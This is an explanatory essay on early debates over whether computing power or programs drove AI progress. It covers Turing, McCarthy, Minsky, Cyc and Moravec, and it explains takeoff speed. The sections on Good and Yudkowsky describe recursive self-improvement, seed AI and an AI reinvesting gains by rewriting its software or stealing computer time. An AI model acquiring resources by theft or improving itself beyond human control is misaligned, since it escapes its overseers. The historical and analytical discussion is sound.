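# Computing power or hand-written code: what early thinkers expected to drive AI progress and takeoff

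## Compute, algorithms and takeoff: the basic ideas

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence in people, such as reading, planning and inventing. Since the field began in the 1950s, people who expected it to reach human level have disagreed about what was missing. Some thought computers were already fast enough, or nearly so, and nobody had yet found the right program. Others thought computers had far too little computing power. Each view came with its own expectations about when human-level AI would arrive, how suddenly it would improve after that, and who would build it.

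*Compute* is the amount of calculation available for, or used in, building or running an AI system. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures the speed of a machine. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure for getting a result, and a program is an algorithm in a form that a computer can follow. A machine's speed doesn't depend on the quality of the algorithms it runs, so people could argue about which of the two was holding AI back.

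### Reading a digit by written rules

Recognising handwritten digits illustrates the difference well because engineers have done it both ways. At the 1964 World's Fair in New York, IBM showed a machine that read a date in a visitor's handwriting and displayed a newspaper headline from that date. Fund, in *This Date in History*, writes that the exhibit was probably based on a method that the IBM researcher E. C. Greanias and colleagues published in 1963.

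A scanner found the digit on the card, measured its size and position, and then scanned it again in more detail. The circuits divided the digit into twelve zones, three across and four down, and registered which of eight compass directions the line took in each zone. The engineers had looked through 3,000 sample digits and used their own judgement to decide which straight strokes, line ends, closed loops and open hollows marked each numeral. To identify a 5, the circuit followed the outline and checked a series of conditions in order. The first was a line heading east in the second row, or east or southeast in the third. The next was a line heading west in the bottom row. A 3 could also pass all of these tests, so the engineers added a rule rejecting any digit with a particular feature that 3s have and 5s lack.

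IBM asked writers to avoid curls, heavy slanting and large breaks in the line. In a trial on new samples the machine read 92% of digits correctly, and 99.3% when the writers had learned to form digits that suited it.

Greanias and colleagues put their rules into circuits, but their approach is the same as in *hand-written code*, where people write rules, knowledge and procedures directly into the program. The system can do only what somebody has already worked out and specified. Michael Nielsen explains why this quickly gets hard in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. A 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right, but anyone who tries to turn that description into a precise rule runs into exceptions and special cases. More compute helps little, because a faster computer running the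 same rules makes the same mistakes.

### Reading a digit with a trained network

Nielsen's own program is 74 lines long and contains no description of any digit. It sets up a *neural network*, a large formula made of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by a set of numbers called weights, $w$, adds one more number, the bias $b$, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

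$$\text{output} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The digit comes in as 784 brightness values, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image. These feed 30 units in a middle layer, which feed 10 output units, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The network's answer is the digit whose output unit has the highest value. The network has 23,820 weights and 40 biases, which are random at the start, so its first answers are worthless.

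*Training* is what turns these numbers into useful ones. It needs *data*, in this case 50,000 images of digits with the correct answers attached. The program runs ten images through the network, measures how far the outputs lie from the correct ones, and works out for every weight and bias which way a small change would reduce the error. Then it shifts all of them slightly in that direction:

$$v \rightarrow v - \eta \nabla C$$

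Here $v$ stands for all the weights and biases, $C$ for the error, $\nabla C$ for the list of slopes that give the effect of each number on the error, and $\eta$ for the size of the step, which researchers call the learning rate. The program repeats this until it has gone through the whole set 30 times. At its best the network then classified 95.42% of 10,000 test images correctly, none of which had played any part in training. (IBM's machine faced different digits under different conditions, so the two scores do not show which method reads better.)

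Reading one digit takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or roughly 48,000 FLOP. Training takes about three times as much compute per image, because working out the corrections takes around twice as many operations as producing the answer. With 50,000 images and 30 passes, the total comes to about 200 billion FLOP, or several million times the compute needed to read a single digit. Very large systems also take far more compute to train than to use once.

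Nielsen's variations on the program also show the separate effects of compute and algorithm. With 100 units in the middle layer instead of 30, training takes a little over three times the compute, and accuracy rose to 96.59%. That gain is not very solid, since Nielsen reports the best of three runs and readers who repeated the exercise got quite varied results. The learning rate had a much clearer effect. When Nielsen cut $\eta$ from 3.0 to 0.001 and kept the larger network, the data and the number of operations the same, accuracy after 30 passes was 21.42%, so one badly chosen number had wasted nearly all of the compute. More compute can partly make up for a poor algorithm, though. Accuracy was still rising slowly after those 30 passes, so a much longer run might have recovered some of the loss.

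Researchers measure *algorithmic efficiency* by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same accuracy with a quarter of the operations, efficiency has risen fourfold. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A laboratory that doubles its chips and adopts this new method increases its effective compute eightfold.

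*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) says that learning displaced written rules in this field because of cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases of examples, and learning techniques powerful enough to exploit them. The change therefore required compute, data and algorithms together. The paper also warns that no learning technique works without some prior knowledge of the task. People designed the structure of its best networks around the way shapes behave in images, so the difference between hand-written and learned systems is a matter of degree.

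"A better program" can therefore mean either more and better rules, which people must supply, or a better learning procedure, which may be very short but does nothing without compute and data. Early writers on AI did not always distinguish the two.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic argument about what follows human-level AI comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention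 people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Turing already expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, as Muehlhauser (2012) quotes him in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good supplied a mechanism, now called *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves the design of AI and each gain helps produce the next. He used it to answer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless because it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent one could be built for twice the cost.

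Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the argument premise by premise and finds that it depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer, assuming intelligence can be measured on a scale that makes such a comparison meaningful. But if a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence keeps increasing but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Good gives no reason to expect one series rather than the other. Chalmers adds that intelligence may have an upper limit, or that more intelligent systems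 may not be better designers.

Good, who originated the idea of an intelligence explosion, did not side clearly with either computing power or programming. He also left open what exactly the machine would improve. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine", which covers both using parts more efficiently and adding more of them. In the same essay, Good credited recent progress to better computers and better programming, "especially the latter". Yet by 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be very expensive, with a vast artificial neural network and millions of units working in parallel. He expected it to learn language by reward and correction, much as a child does, so its designers would not have to solve every problem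 of meaning beforehand. He was not certain that the hardware would be parallel, because a computer with reliable components might need fewer operations than a brain.

### Fast and slow takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. The speed of takeoff is separate from when it starts. Someone could, without contradiction, expect human-level AI to be a century away and to become superhuman within a week of arriving.

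Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who did much to develop Good's idea, treats the speed of takeoff as a question about investment. An AI can put its work into more computers, faster computers or better algorithms. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If the return is too small, progress fizzles out. If each round returns slightly more than was put into it, AI speeds up the economy gradually and people have some time to react. If the return is large and quick, the result is an explosion. Yudkowsky writes that the AI can then reinvest its gains "without the need to build new chip factories first", by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers.

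### How the missing ingredient bears on takeoff

The remark about chip factories connects what drives AI progress to how takeoff would happen. Suppose the only thing missing for human-level AI is an idea that can be written as a program. Then progress can be sudden, because the computers needed to run the program already exist when someone finishes it. It can be cheap, because the work is mostly thinking, and private, because a few people with ordinary machines might do it unnoticed. It is also hard to forecast, because nobody can measure how close people are to an insight they have not had. Once the program reaches human level, it can search for more ideas of the same kind, and each round takes only as long as writing and testing new code.

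If AI lacks computing power instead, almost all of these conclusions are reversed. Someone has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity, and chip factories take years to build, which favours large companies and governments over small groups. Outsiders can estimate how fast computing power is growing by counting chips and following spending. A human-level AI that needs ten times the compute to improve further must wait for manufacturers to supply it, however clever its plans.

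This is only a conditional claim, and in practice the two cases mix. If an idea arrives late, there may already be a *hardware overhang*, a stock of computers much larger than the first human-level program needs. A small idea may also require enormous experiments to find. And a gradual, visible build-up doesn't guarantee a gradual result. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by adding uranium bricks layer by layer. Below a critical point, the neutron level rose and settled after each adjustment. Just above it, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky says explicitly that this is not evidence about AI, but it shows that someone can watch every brick go in and still need a theory to know when the reactor's behaviour will change.

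Many of AI's founders thought programs were the missing ingredient, and this view lasted. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck was software, and the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem". Yudkowsky drew the boldest conclusion from this view, that a *seed AI*, a program that starts below human level and rewrites itself, could take off quickly on modest hardware. A smaller group held that computing power sets the pace. The builders of the largest modern systems came to combine parts of both views, holding that fairly simple learning methods keep improving with more compute and data.

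They still disagree about how much computing power a human-level mind needs, and about whether better algorithms come from thinking or from large experiments. If large experiments are needed, research runs into a *compute bottleneck* however many researchers there are. Some expect a *software-only takeoff*, in which better algorithms take AI far past human level while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Others think the limited number of chips would hold progress back.

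## The founders' view: machines were fast enough, programs were missing

### Turing's estimates

The idea that AI mainly lacked programs is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He suggested running the experiment at the end of the century. He thought engineers would have to improve their machines by then and probably would, but he wrote that "the problem is mainly one of programming".

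Turing began by estimating how much memory a machine would need. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ bits. He favoured the low end, and thought that most of the storage held visual impressions and that the higher kinds of thinking used very little of it. He would be surprised if the imitation game took more than $10^9$ bits, at least against a blind opponent. That is half the figure he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but some 6,000 times the capacity of the computer at Manchester, where he worked, which held about 165,000 bits. He thought a store of $10^7$ bits was already practicable.

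Turing thought the machines probably didn't need to be any faster. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, which he said left a "margin of safety". But this compares only individual parts. A brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working at the same time, while the computers Turing described carried out their instructions one after another. A thousandfold advantage per part is enough only if the task needs a small share of what those cells do. Turing made a similar assumption about storage, believing that thinking needs only a small share of the brain's capacity, but he gave no evidence for it.

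That left the writing of the program. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He doesn't show the multiplication, but it is easy to reconstruct:

$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9$$

So the sixty workers would be filling the entire billion-bit store by hand. Turing remarked that a quicker method seemed desirable.

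Turing's quicker method was a *child machine*, a fairly simple program that could learn and that a teacher would then educate. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that programmers would only have to write the mechanism. He didn't expect anyone to get the design right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. This resembles evolution, but he expected it to go faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to fix it.

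Turing also saw that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment can't receive more bits of information than the number of rewards and punishments. To fill even a hundredth of a billion-bit store, a teacher would have to give ten million of them. Turing therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in a symbolic language as well, and he assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child.

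Computing power hardly matters in Turing's plan for a learning machine, because the teacher sets the pace. Nielsen's digit-reading program goes through 1.5 million graded examples with no teacher present, so its pace depends on the computer. Turing did not foresee that a faster computer would let a learning machine learn from far more examples.

### Dartmouth, McCarthy and Minsky

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) made a similar judgement in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name. They proposed that ten people study the subject for two months the following summer, based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They conceded that existing computers might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions,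 but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. Nathaniel Rochester, one of the four signatories, had helped design IBM's 701 computer, so the group understood hardware.

This claim is weaker than saying the machines were good enough. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and later founded Stanford's AI laboratory, came to hold the stronger view. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier, around 1977, were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He had already taken this position against the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1976.

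McCarthy thought that people and computers fall short in opposite ways. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had suggested that all normal people have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only in quantitative conditions, which McCarthy took to mean things like speed and memory. He thought computers had plenty of both but lacked the mechanisms, because programmers could put in only what they understood well enough. For example, children who can repeat a long string of digits tend to do well at other intellectual tasks, but even an extremely limited computer can repeat digits.

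McCarthy generalized from this, writing that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people at something, its designers have not understood the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. The rule is hard to test, because a program that succeeds with little computation supports it, and so does one that needs an enormous amount, which the rule attributes to its designers' lack of understanding. McCarthy may well be right that a more efficient method usually exists, but people may still find the less efficient one first, which matters a lot for forecasting when AI will arrive or who will build it.

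McCarthy declined to forecast when human-level AI would arrive because he thought it needed new ideas, and nobody can know when somebody will have one. He said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had not given a sufficient basis for optimism about the short term. He also said that his own hope in 1955, that a lot of clever people could make substantial progress in one summer, had been "very much over optimistic".

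Marvin Minsky, who also signed the Dartmouth proposal and co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said less about hardware directly, but some of his forecasts imply a view of it. American Heritage (2001) quotes him as expecting in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Darrach (1970) reported that he expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. If Darrach quoted him correctly, Minsky must have thought the computers of the 1970s were close to sufficient. Shakey, the robot in Darrach's article, had a computer with a little over 7 million bits of memory, less than one megabyte.

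Minsky's research plans are better evidence of what he thought was missing. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) gave the Pentagon's research agency their reasons for studying knowledge and learning instead of theorem-proving or searching through trees of possibilities. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* includes a 1974 passage in which they contrasted a strategy based on knowledge with a "Power strategy", which covered new kinds of computers, such as parallel ones, but also more general methods of deduction and better search algorithms. So Minsky and Papert doubted that any general increase in power would be enough, whether it came from hardware or from algorithms. By better programs they meant programs with more specific knowledge.

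In 2010, Minsky still thought progress in AI depended on how programs were designed. In an interview for NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he recalled that the Dartmouth group had expected machines about as smart as a person within thirty or forty years, and said he still thought that could have happened. He blamed the failure on the disappearance of the great laboratories, the shortage of university posts, and researchers who each hoped that one method would solve everything. In his view, a mind needs twenty or thirty methods and some way of choosing among them. He did not mention slow computers. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram said in a talk, *HAL Isn't Here?*, that standard computers already had enough memory and speed and that basic scientific ideas were missing.

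### Small machines and short rules

This confidence was partly based on theory. Turing had explained that, "considerations of speed apart", one digital computer can imitate any machine that moves in definite steps, as long as it has enough memory and the right program. Because the exception for speed is easy to forget, this equivalence can make the program seem to be what matters and the hardware a practical detail.

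Early programs also did surprising things on very small machines. In 1964 T. G. Evans wrote one that solved the picture puzzles in IQ tests, where figure A is to figure B as figure C is to one of several answers. Minsky and Papert (1971) outline the method in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*. The program describes A, for example as "a square below a circle", and works out what change would turn that description into a description of B. It makes the same change to its description of C, then looks for the answer figure that fits the result. If no figure fits clearly better than the rest, it starts again with different descriptions.

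Evans's program did about as well as fifteen-year-olds on standard tests. Minsky and Papert invited readers to list plausible descriptions of the shapes for themselves and see how hard it is to get beyond a few relations like "inside of", "left of" and "bigger than". Many people had assumed that such puzzles require an intuitive grasp of shapes, or at least an enormous vocabulary for describing them. Minsky and Papert acknowledged that the program could solve only this kind of puzzle and did not improve with practice. Still, if a 1964 computer could match a fifteen-year-old at something that seemed to require insight, it was natural to suppose that writing more programs would let computers match a fifteen-year-old's other abilities.

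McCarthy had a more general reason to expect short rules. From 1958 he tried to express common sense as sentences of mathematical logic, from which a program could work out what to do. He thought that the system Gottlob Frege published in 1879 was nearly expressive enough. One gap was that a new fact never cancels an old conclusion in ordinary logic, whereas people do take conclusions back. They assume a bird can fly, for example, until they hear that it is a penguin. McCarthy therefore extended logic to let a program assume things are normal unless it has information to the contrary. A few such extensions, plus a store of facts, might have been enough to express common sense. In 2007 he told the Computer History Museum that the problem of representing common sense was still unsolved, or at best partly solved.

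These researchers did want better computers and worked hard to get them. McCarthy proposed time-sharing, in which many people use one machine at once, partly because AI researchers needed to sit at a computer and watch their programs run. His group at Stanford proved that the first player wins a version of the board game kalah with three stones in each pit. Their programs' results suggested the same for four, five or six stones, but their computer was not powerful enough to prove it. The group moved to a larger machine and then upgraded it repeatedly. Computing power limited what McCarthy's group could do, but he didn't think a lack of it was what prevented them from reaching human-level AI.

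### The combinatorial explosion

The founders' best argument against relying on faster machines comes from the mathematics of search. Suppose that a program plays a game by trying every possible move, then every reply, then every answer to each reply. With $b$ possible moves in each position, looking $d$ moves ahead means examining

$$N = b^d$$

positions. In chess $b$ is around 35, counting each player's turn as one move. Looking four moves ahead takes about 1.5 million positions, and looking six ahead takes about 1.8 billion. AI researchers call this kind of growth the *combinatorial explosion*. A machine that is $k$ times faster can look further ahead by

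$$\Delta d = \frac{\log k}{\log b} = \frac{\log 1000}{\log 35} \approx 1.9$$

moves when $k$ is 1,000. If computers double in speed every two years, twenty years of progress lets the program see about one extra turn for each player.

A good idea can achieve far more than a faster computer. McCarthy was one of several people who came up with a shortcut called alpha-beta. If a move allows the opponent to capture the queen, the program doesn't need to examine the opponent's other replies, because that one reply already rules out the move. The final choice is as good as if the program had examined everything. With $b$ possible moves at each turn and a search $d$ moves deep, the number of positions falls from $b^d$ to roughly $2b^{d/2}$ when the program happens to try the best moves first. Looking eight moves ahead in chess then takes about 3 million positions instead of 2.25 trillion, a reduction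 of around 750,000 times, which no computer manufacturer could match with faster hardware.

But the same formula shows that better algorithms can make hardware more valuable. With alpha-beta at its best, each further move multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35, so a machine 1,000 times faster can look nearly four moves further ahead instead of two. The formula also doesn't measure how much an extra move improves play, and in chess a few extra moves turned out to help a great deal. And not every method searches through combinations. The computation needed to train a network like Nielsen's grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights and the number of examples, rather than exponentially.

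The best-known use of the argument was an attack on AI as a whole. Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill, an outsider, to survey the field, and published his survey with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill, who spent two months on the work, singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of AI's disappointments. He meant that the number of ways a program can group the items in its store of knowledge grows much faster than the store. 1,000 facts can form about 166 million different sets of three, and 10,000 facts can form about 167 billion. In theorem-proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

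Lighthill found that programs did better when programmers gave them a lot of detailed human knowledge about a narrow subject. He took this as bad news for AI, because the intelligence then came from the people. The program hardest to square with his view was Terry Winograd's, which could converse in typed text about coloured blocks on a table and stack them on command. Lighthill admired it, but noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were only just enough for a slow conversation about this tiny world. He expected the combinatorial explosion to work "violently" against any extension to a much wider one. British scientists lost confidence in AI for almost a decade after the report.

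McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He was right, since the Dartmouth proposal had already called trying every possible answer inefficient. Researchers develop heuristics, or rules of thumb, to cut the search down, though McCarthy admitted that some had briefly expected too much of general heuristics. He thought Lighthill had missed the real difficulty, which was how to represent knowledge of the world in a program at all. Most AI researchers thought they needed more progress on this before machines could acquire much knowledge for themselves.

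Lighthill's survey also contains evidence that machine capacity mattered more than either man allowed. He listed limited computer power among the reasons why robots worked only on chessboards and table tops, and called the computer time needed to tell everyday objects apart "most discouraging". So early programs succeeded on small machines partly because researchers chose problems that small machines could handle. Lighthill also thought that getting machines to recognize handwritten characters was completely out of reach. Trained networks later did it well, using cheap computing and large sets of examples, without anyone writing down the knowledge he thought was necessary.

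### Cyc: common sense by hand

If programs mainly lack knowledge, people can try writing it all down. Programmers first did this for single subjects, in programs called expert systems. One of the earliest was MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. According to McCarthy, it did better than medical students or practising doctors as long as its users respected its limits. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, hospitals, death or events happening in time, so its users had to supply the common sense.

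The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to give a machine everyday knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and about ten years later he moved the project to his own company, Cycorp. Lenat argued that people learn new things by connecting them to what they already know, so a program that knows almost nothing can learn very little. Reading an encyclopedia wouldn't help at first, because its writers leave out what every reader knows, such as that people who have died stay dead. His staff would therefore write this knowledge by hand, as the equivalent of the first years of education for Turing's child machine, until the program knew enough to read and learn the rest.

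The staff wrote their statements in a formal language based on logic and sorted them into contexts, so that vampires could exist in fiction but not in everyday life. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc held some 24.5 million rules and other statements, and the project had used more than a thousand person-years. (Turing's sixty workers would have put in 3,000.) The 1986 and 2017 rule counts may not cover quite the same kinds of statement, but the original estimate was clearly far too low. Faster computers could do little to speed up the work, since its pace depended on how quickly people could write.

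Cyc could answer questions by chaining together facts that nobody had combined, and show each step of its reasoning. The Cleveland Clinic used it to turn doctors' questions about groups of patients into precise database searches. But search was a problem here too, because general logical deduction over so many statements was too slow. Cycorp therefore added about a thousand specialised reasoning modules for particular kinds of question. Gaps in the knowledge could also produce absurd results. In one early story, a man named Fred shaved with an electric razor. Cyc's rules stated that people have no electrical parts, but the program treated the razor as part of Fred, so it output a question about whether he was still a person while shaving.

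The economist Robin Hanson admired the project, but Cyc never became able to learn mainly by reading. McCarthy called its collection of facts "large but spotty" in 2007. Cycorp kept most of the system private and published few results on standard tests, so it is hard to say how far short it fell. Nobody else has tried writing rules by hand on this scale, so Cyc is the best evidence available, and it counts heavily against the idea that enough rules would eventually produce common sense.

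This failure counts much less against McCarthy. He wrote that only a few people expected human-level AI to come from assembling vast knowledge bases in the existing languages, and that most researchers thought it required new fundamental ideas. A program built on such an idea might still have run on a 1977 computer, and a failed attempt without one doesn't rule that out.

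## The hardware view: computing power sets the pace

Hans Moravec, one of McCarthy's doctoral students, disagreed with him that computers lacked only the right program. Moravec's work on vision convinced him that they were much too weak. At the Stanford laboratory in the 1970s, he wrote programs to steer a wheeled robot by television camera. Each picture contained about a million points. According to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, the computer needed seconds to touch every point, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to match the views from two eyes. Human vision does far more every tenth of a second. McCarthy worked mainly on reasoning, where programs already did well at narrow tasks, so it was easier for him to believe that the right program would be enough.

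### Moravec's essay of 1976

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) thought engineers could produce intelligence fairly quickly, because it had evolved several times without any theory to guide it. Octopuses, birds and mammals developed much of their intelligence separately, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and people was something like a hydra with a primitive net of nerves.

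He compared AI to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but people found it "heartbreakingly difficult" while their engines were too weak for their weight, as with Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft. With enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers learn aerodynamics best after flying some bad aeroplanes. In the same way, AI researchers without enough computing power had to look for methods that needed little computation, and such methods might not exist. With more power they could test competing methods and improve on the ones that worked. Better programs would also help people write programs, so even clumsy early systems would contribute to their own improvement. This is a version of Good's recursive self-improvement, but it starts with plentiful hardware and people still do part of the work.

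To estimate how much power was missing, Moravec compared human vision with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. He took as his unit one simple operation on a whole picture, such as subtracting from each point the average brightness around it. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he assumed a picture of a million points. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that performs one simple operation, so he assumed a thousand operations per picture. The eye takes in about ten pictures a second. That makes 10,000 whole-picture operations a second, or 10 billion operations on single points. A carefully written PDP-10 program needed 160 seconds for one whole-picture operation, so it managed 1/160 of one per second:

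$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 10}{1/160} = 1{,}600{,}000$$

Moravec then cut his estimate by a factor of ten, because a program needn't apply every operation to every part of every picture. He rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone.

His second estimate covered the whole brain and used information theory. If a device can move to any of $N$ equally likely states in time $t$, its computing power is

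$$\frac{\log_2 N}{t}$$

bits per second. Moravec assumed 40 billion nerve cells, each of which can switch on or off a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. He put the PDP-10 at no more than about 10 million, and called the difference a factor of about a million.

The two results agree less well than they seem to, because Moravec counted the brain's individual parts but the computer's instructions. He pointed out that a processor made of 100,000 devices, each switching ten million times a second, would score a trillion bits per second if someone could rewire it for every new task. By that count the brain is only 40 times ahead. He attributed much of the gap to the performance lost in making a computer programmable. That loss is real, but the factor of a million depends heavily on how one counts.

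Moravec expected the gap to close within ten years. The price of electronic parts had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950, and he thought microprocessors would bring a hundredfold fall in the next five years and another tenfold fall in the five after that. He estimated that $1,000 already bought a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. A million of these would cost a billion dollars in 1976, but the same power would cost a million dollars in 1986. Much of the essay describes how to connect and program so many processors. In a later version sold to the science fiction magazine *Analog*, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) expected human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

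This was far too optimistic even about prices. Moravec's later figures show that a personal computer about as fast as a PDP-10 cost $1,000 in 1990. He had used that price as his starting point in 1976, about fourteen years too early.

### Why so few researchers asked for more power

Moravec thought the shortage of computing power was distorting the field, and he ended the 1976 essay by asking why so few of his colleagues agreed. Early researchers had suspected that their machines were too small, he wrote, but hoped that clever mathematics and better computers would soon make up the difference. Computers then improved tenfold every five years while AI produced very little. Researchers stopped mentioning the problem, partly because they could do nothing about it and partly because they feared losing their funding if AI looked impractical. Moravec also accused influential colleagues of snobbery.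 He said they wanted AI to be like theoretical physics, so that building the machine would be trivial once someone found the laws of intelligence, and they looked down on the idea that it might be an engineering problem of scale and complexity.

Moravec later gave a less hostile explanation in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). The first computers did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks, so people naturally thought they were very powerful. But computers do arithmetic with as few parts as possible, while people do it extremely badly, using tens of billions of nerve cells to handle about one digit a second. A brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would outperform the early computers a millionfold. Researchers working on reasoning and games had little reason to notice this gap, but those working on vision and robots encountered it immediately.

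Turing's comparison with single nerve cells and McCarthy's point about repeating digits both relied on measures on which computers were already ahead.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy (1976) answered the essay the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that the AI ideas of the time would be enough for human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. But he conceded that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence may well include the million-fold increase".

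With that concession, the two men were closer than their slogans suggest. McCarthy was mostly talking about what is possible in principle, and Moravec about what researchers would manage first, which is what someone needs to know to forecast when AI will arrive.

Moravec and McCarthy disagreed directly about brute force, meaning methods that rely on huge amounts of calculation instead of insight. Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false", and he had a good way to test the claim. As Turing had pointed out, a slow computer with enough memory can do whatever a fast one does, only later. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could apply all thousand operations to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer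 time. On the laboratory's newer machine, the KL-10, the job would take about nine hours. If only computing power was missing, Moravec should have been able to run a program overnight and have it understand one picture by morning.

He had no such program, and the comparison with flight fails here. Everyone can tell whether a shingle is in the air, and an engine pushes whatever someone attaches it to. More computing power does nothing without a program to run, and in 1976 nobody knew which thousand operations to apply.

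But McCarthy's test doesn't show that power was unimportant, because an overnight demonstration is possible only for a program that someone has already written or trained. Nobody writes a working vision program at the first attempt, and a researcher who waits two days for each result can try fewer than 200 versions a year. Moravec had made roughly this point when he said that faster machines would let people compare methods by experiment. Neither man counted the computing that learning would take. If a program of the size Moravec had in mind needed as many graded images as Nielsen's digit reader, 1.5 million, and took two days to process each one, a single training run on a PDP-10 would last more than 7,000 years.

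By 1980 a slightly faster computer was guiding Moravec's robot around obstacles by stereoscopic vision. It took five hours to travel 30 metres.

### The forecasts of 1988 and 1998

Moravec revised his forecasts several times. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, lists the estimates he had used for the brain and the machines he had expected to match it:

| Time of forecast | Brain, operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
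|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, in a project on the scale of Apollo | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The dates moved mainly because Moravec assumed somebody would pay for an enormous machine when he gave the first two, but had decided by the last two that nobody would. In 1998 he asked why anyone would use a scarce twenty-million-dollar computer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply.

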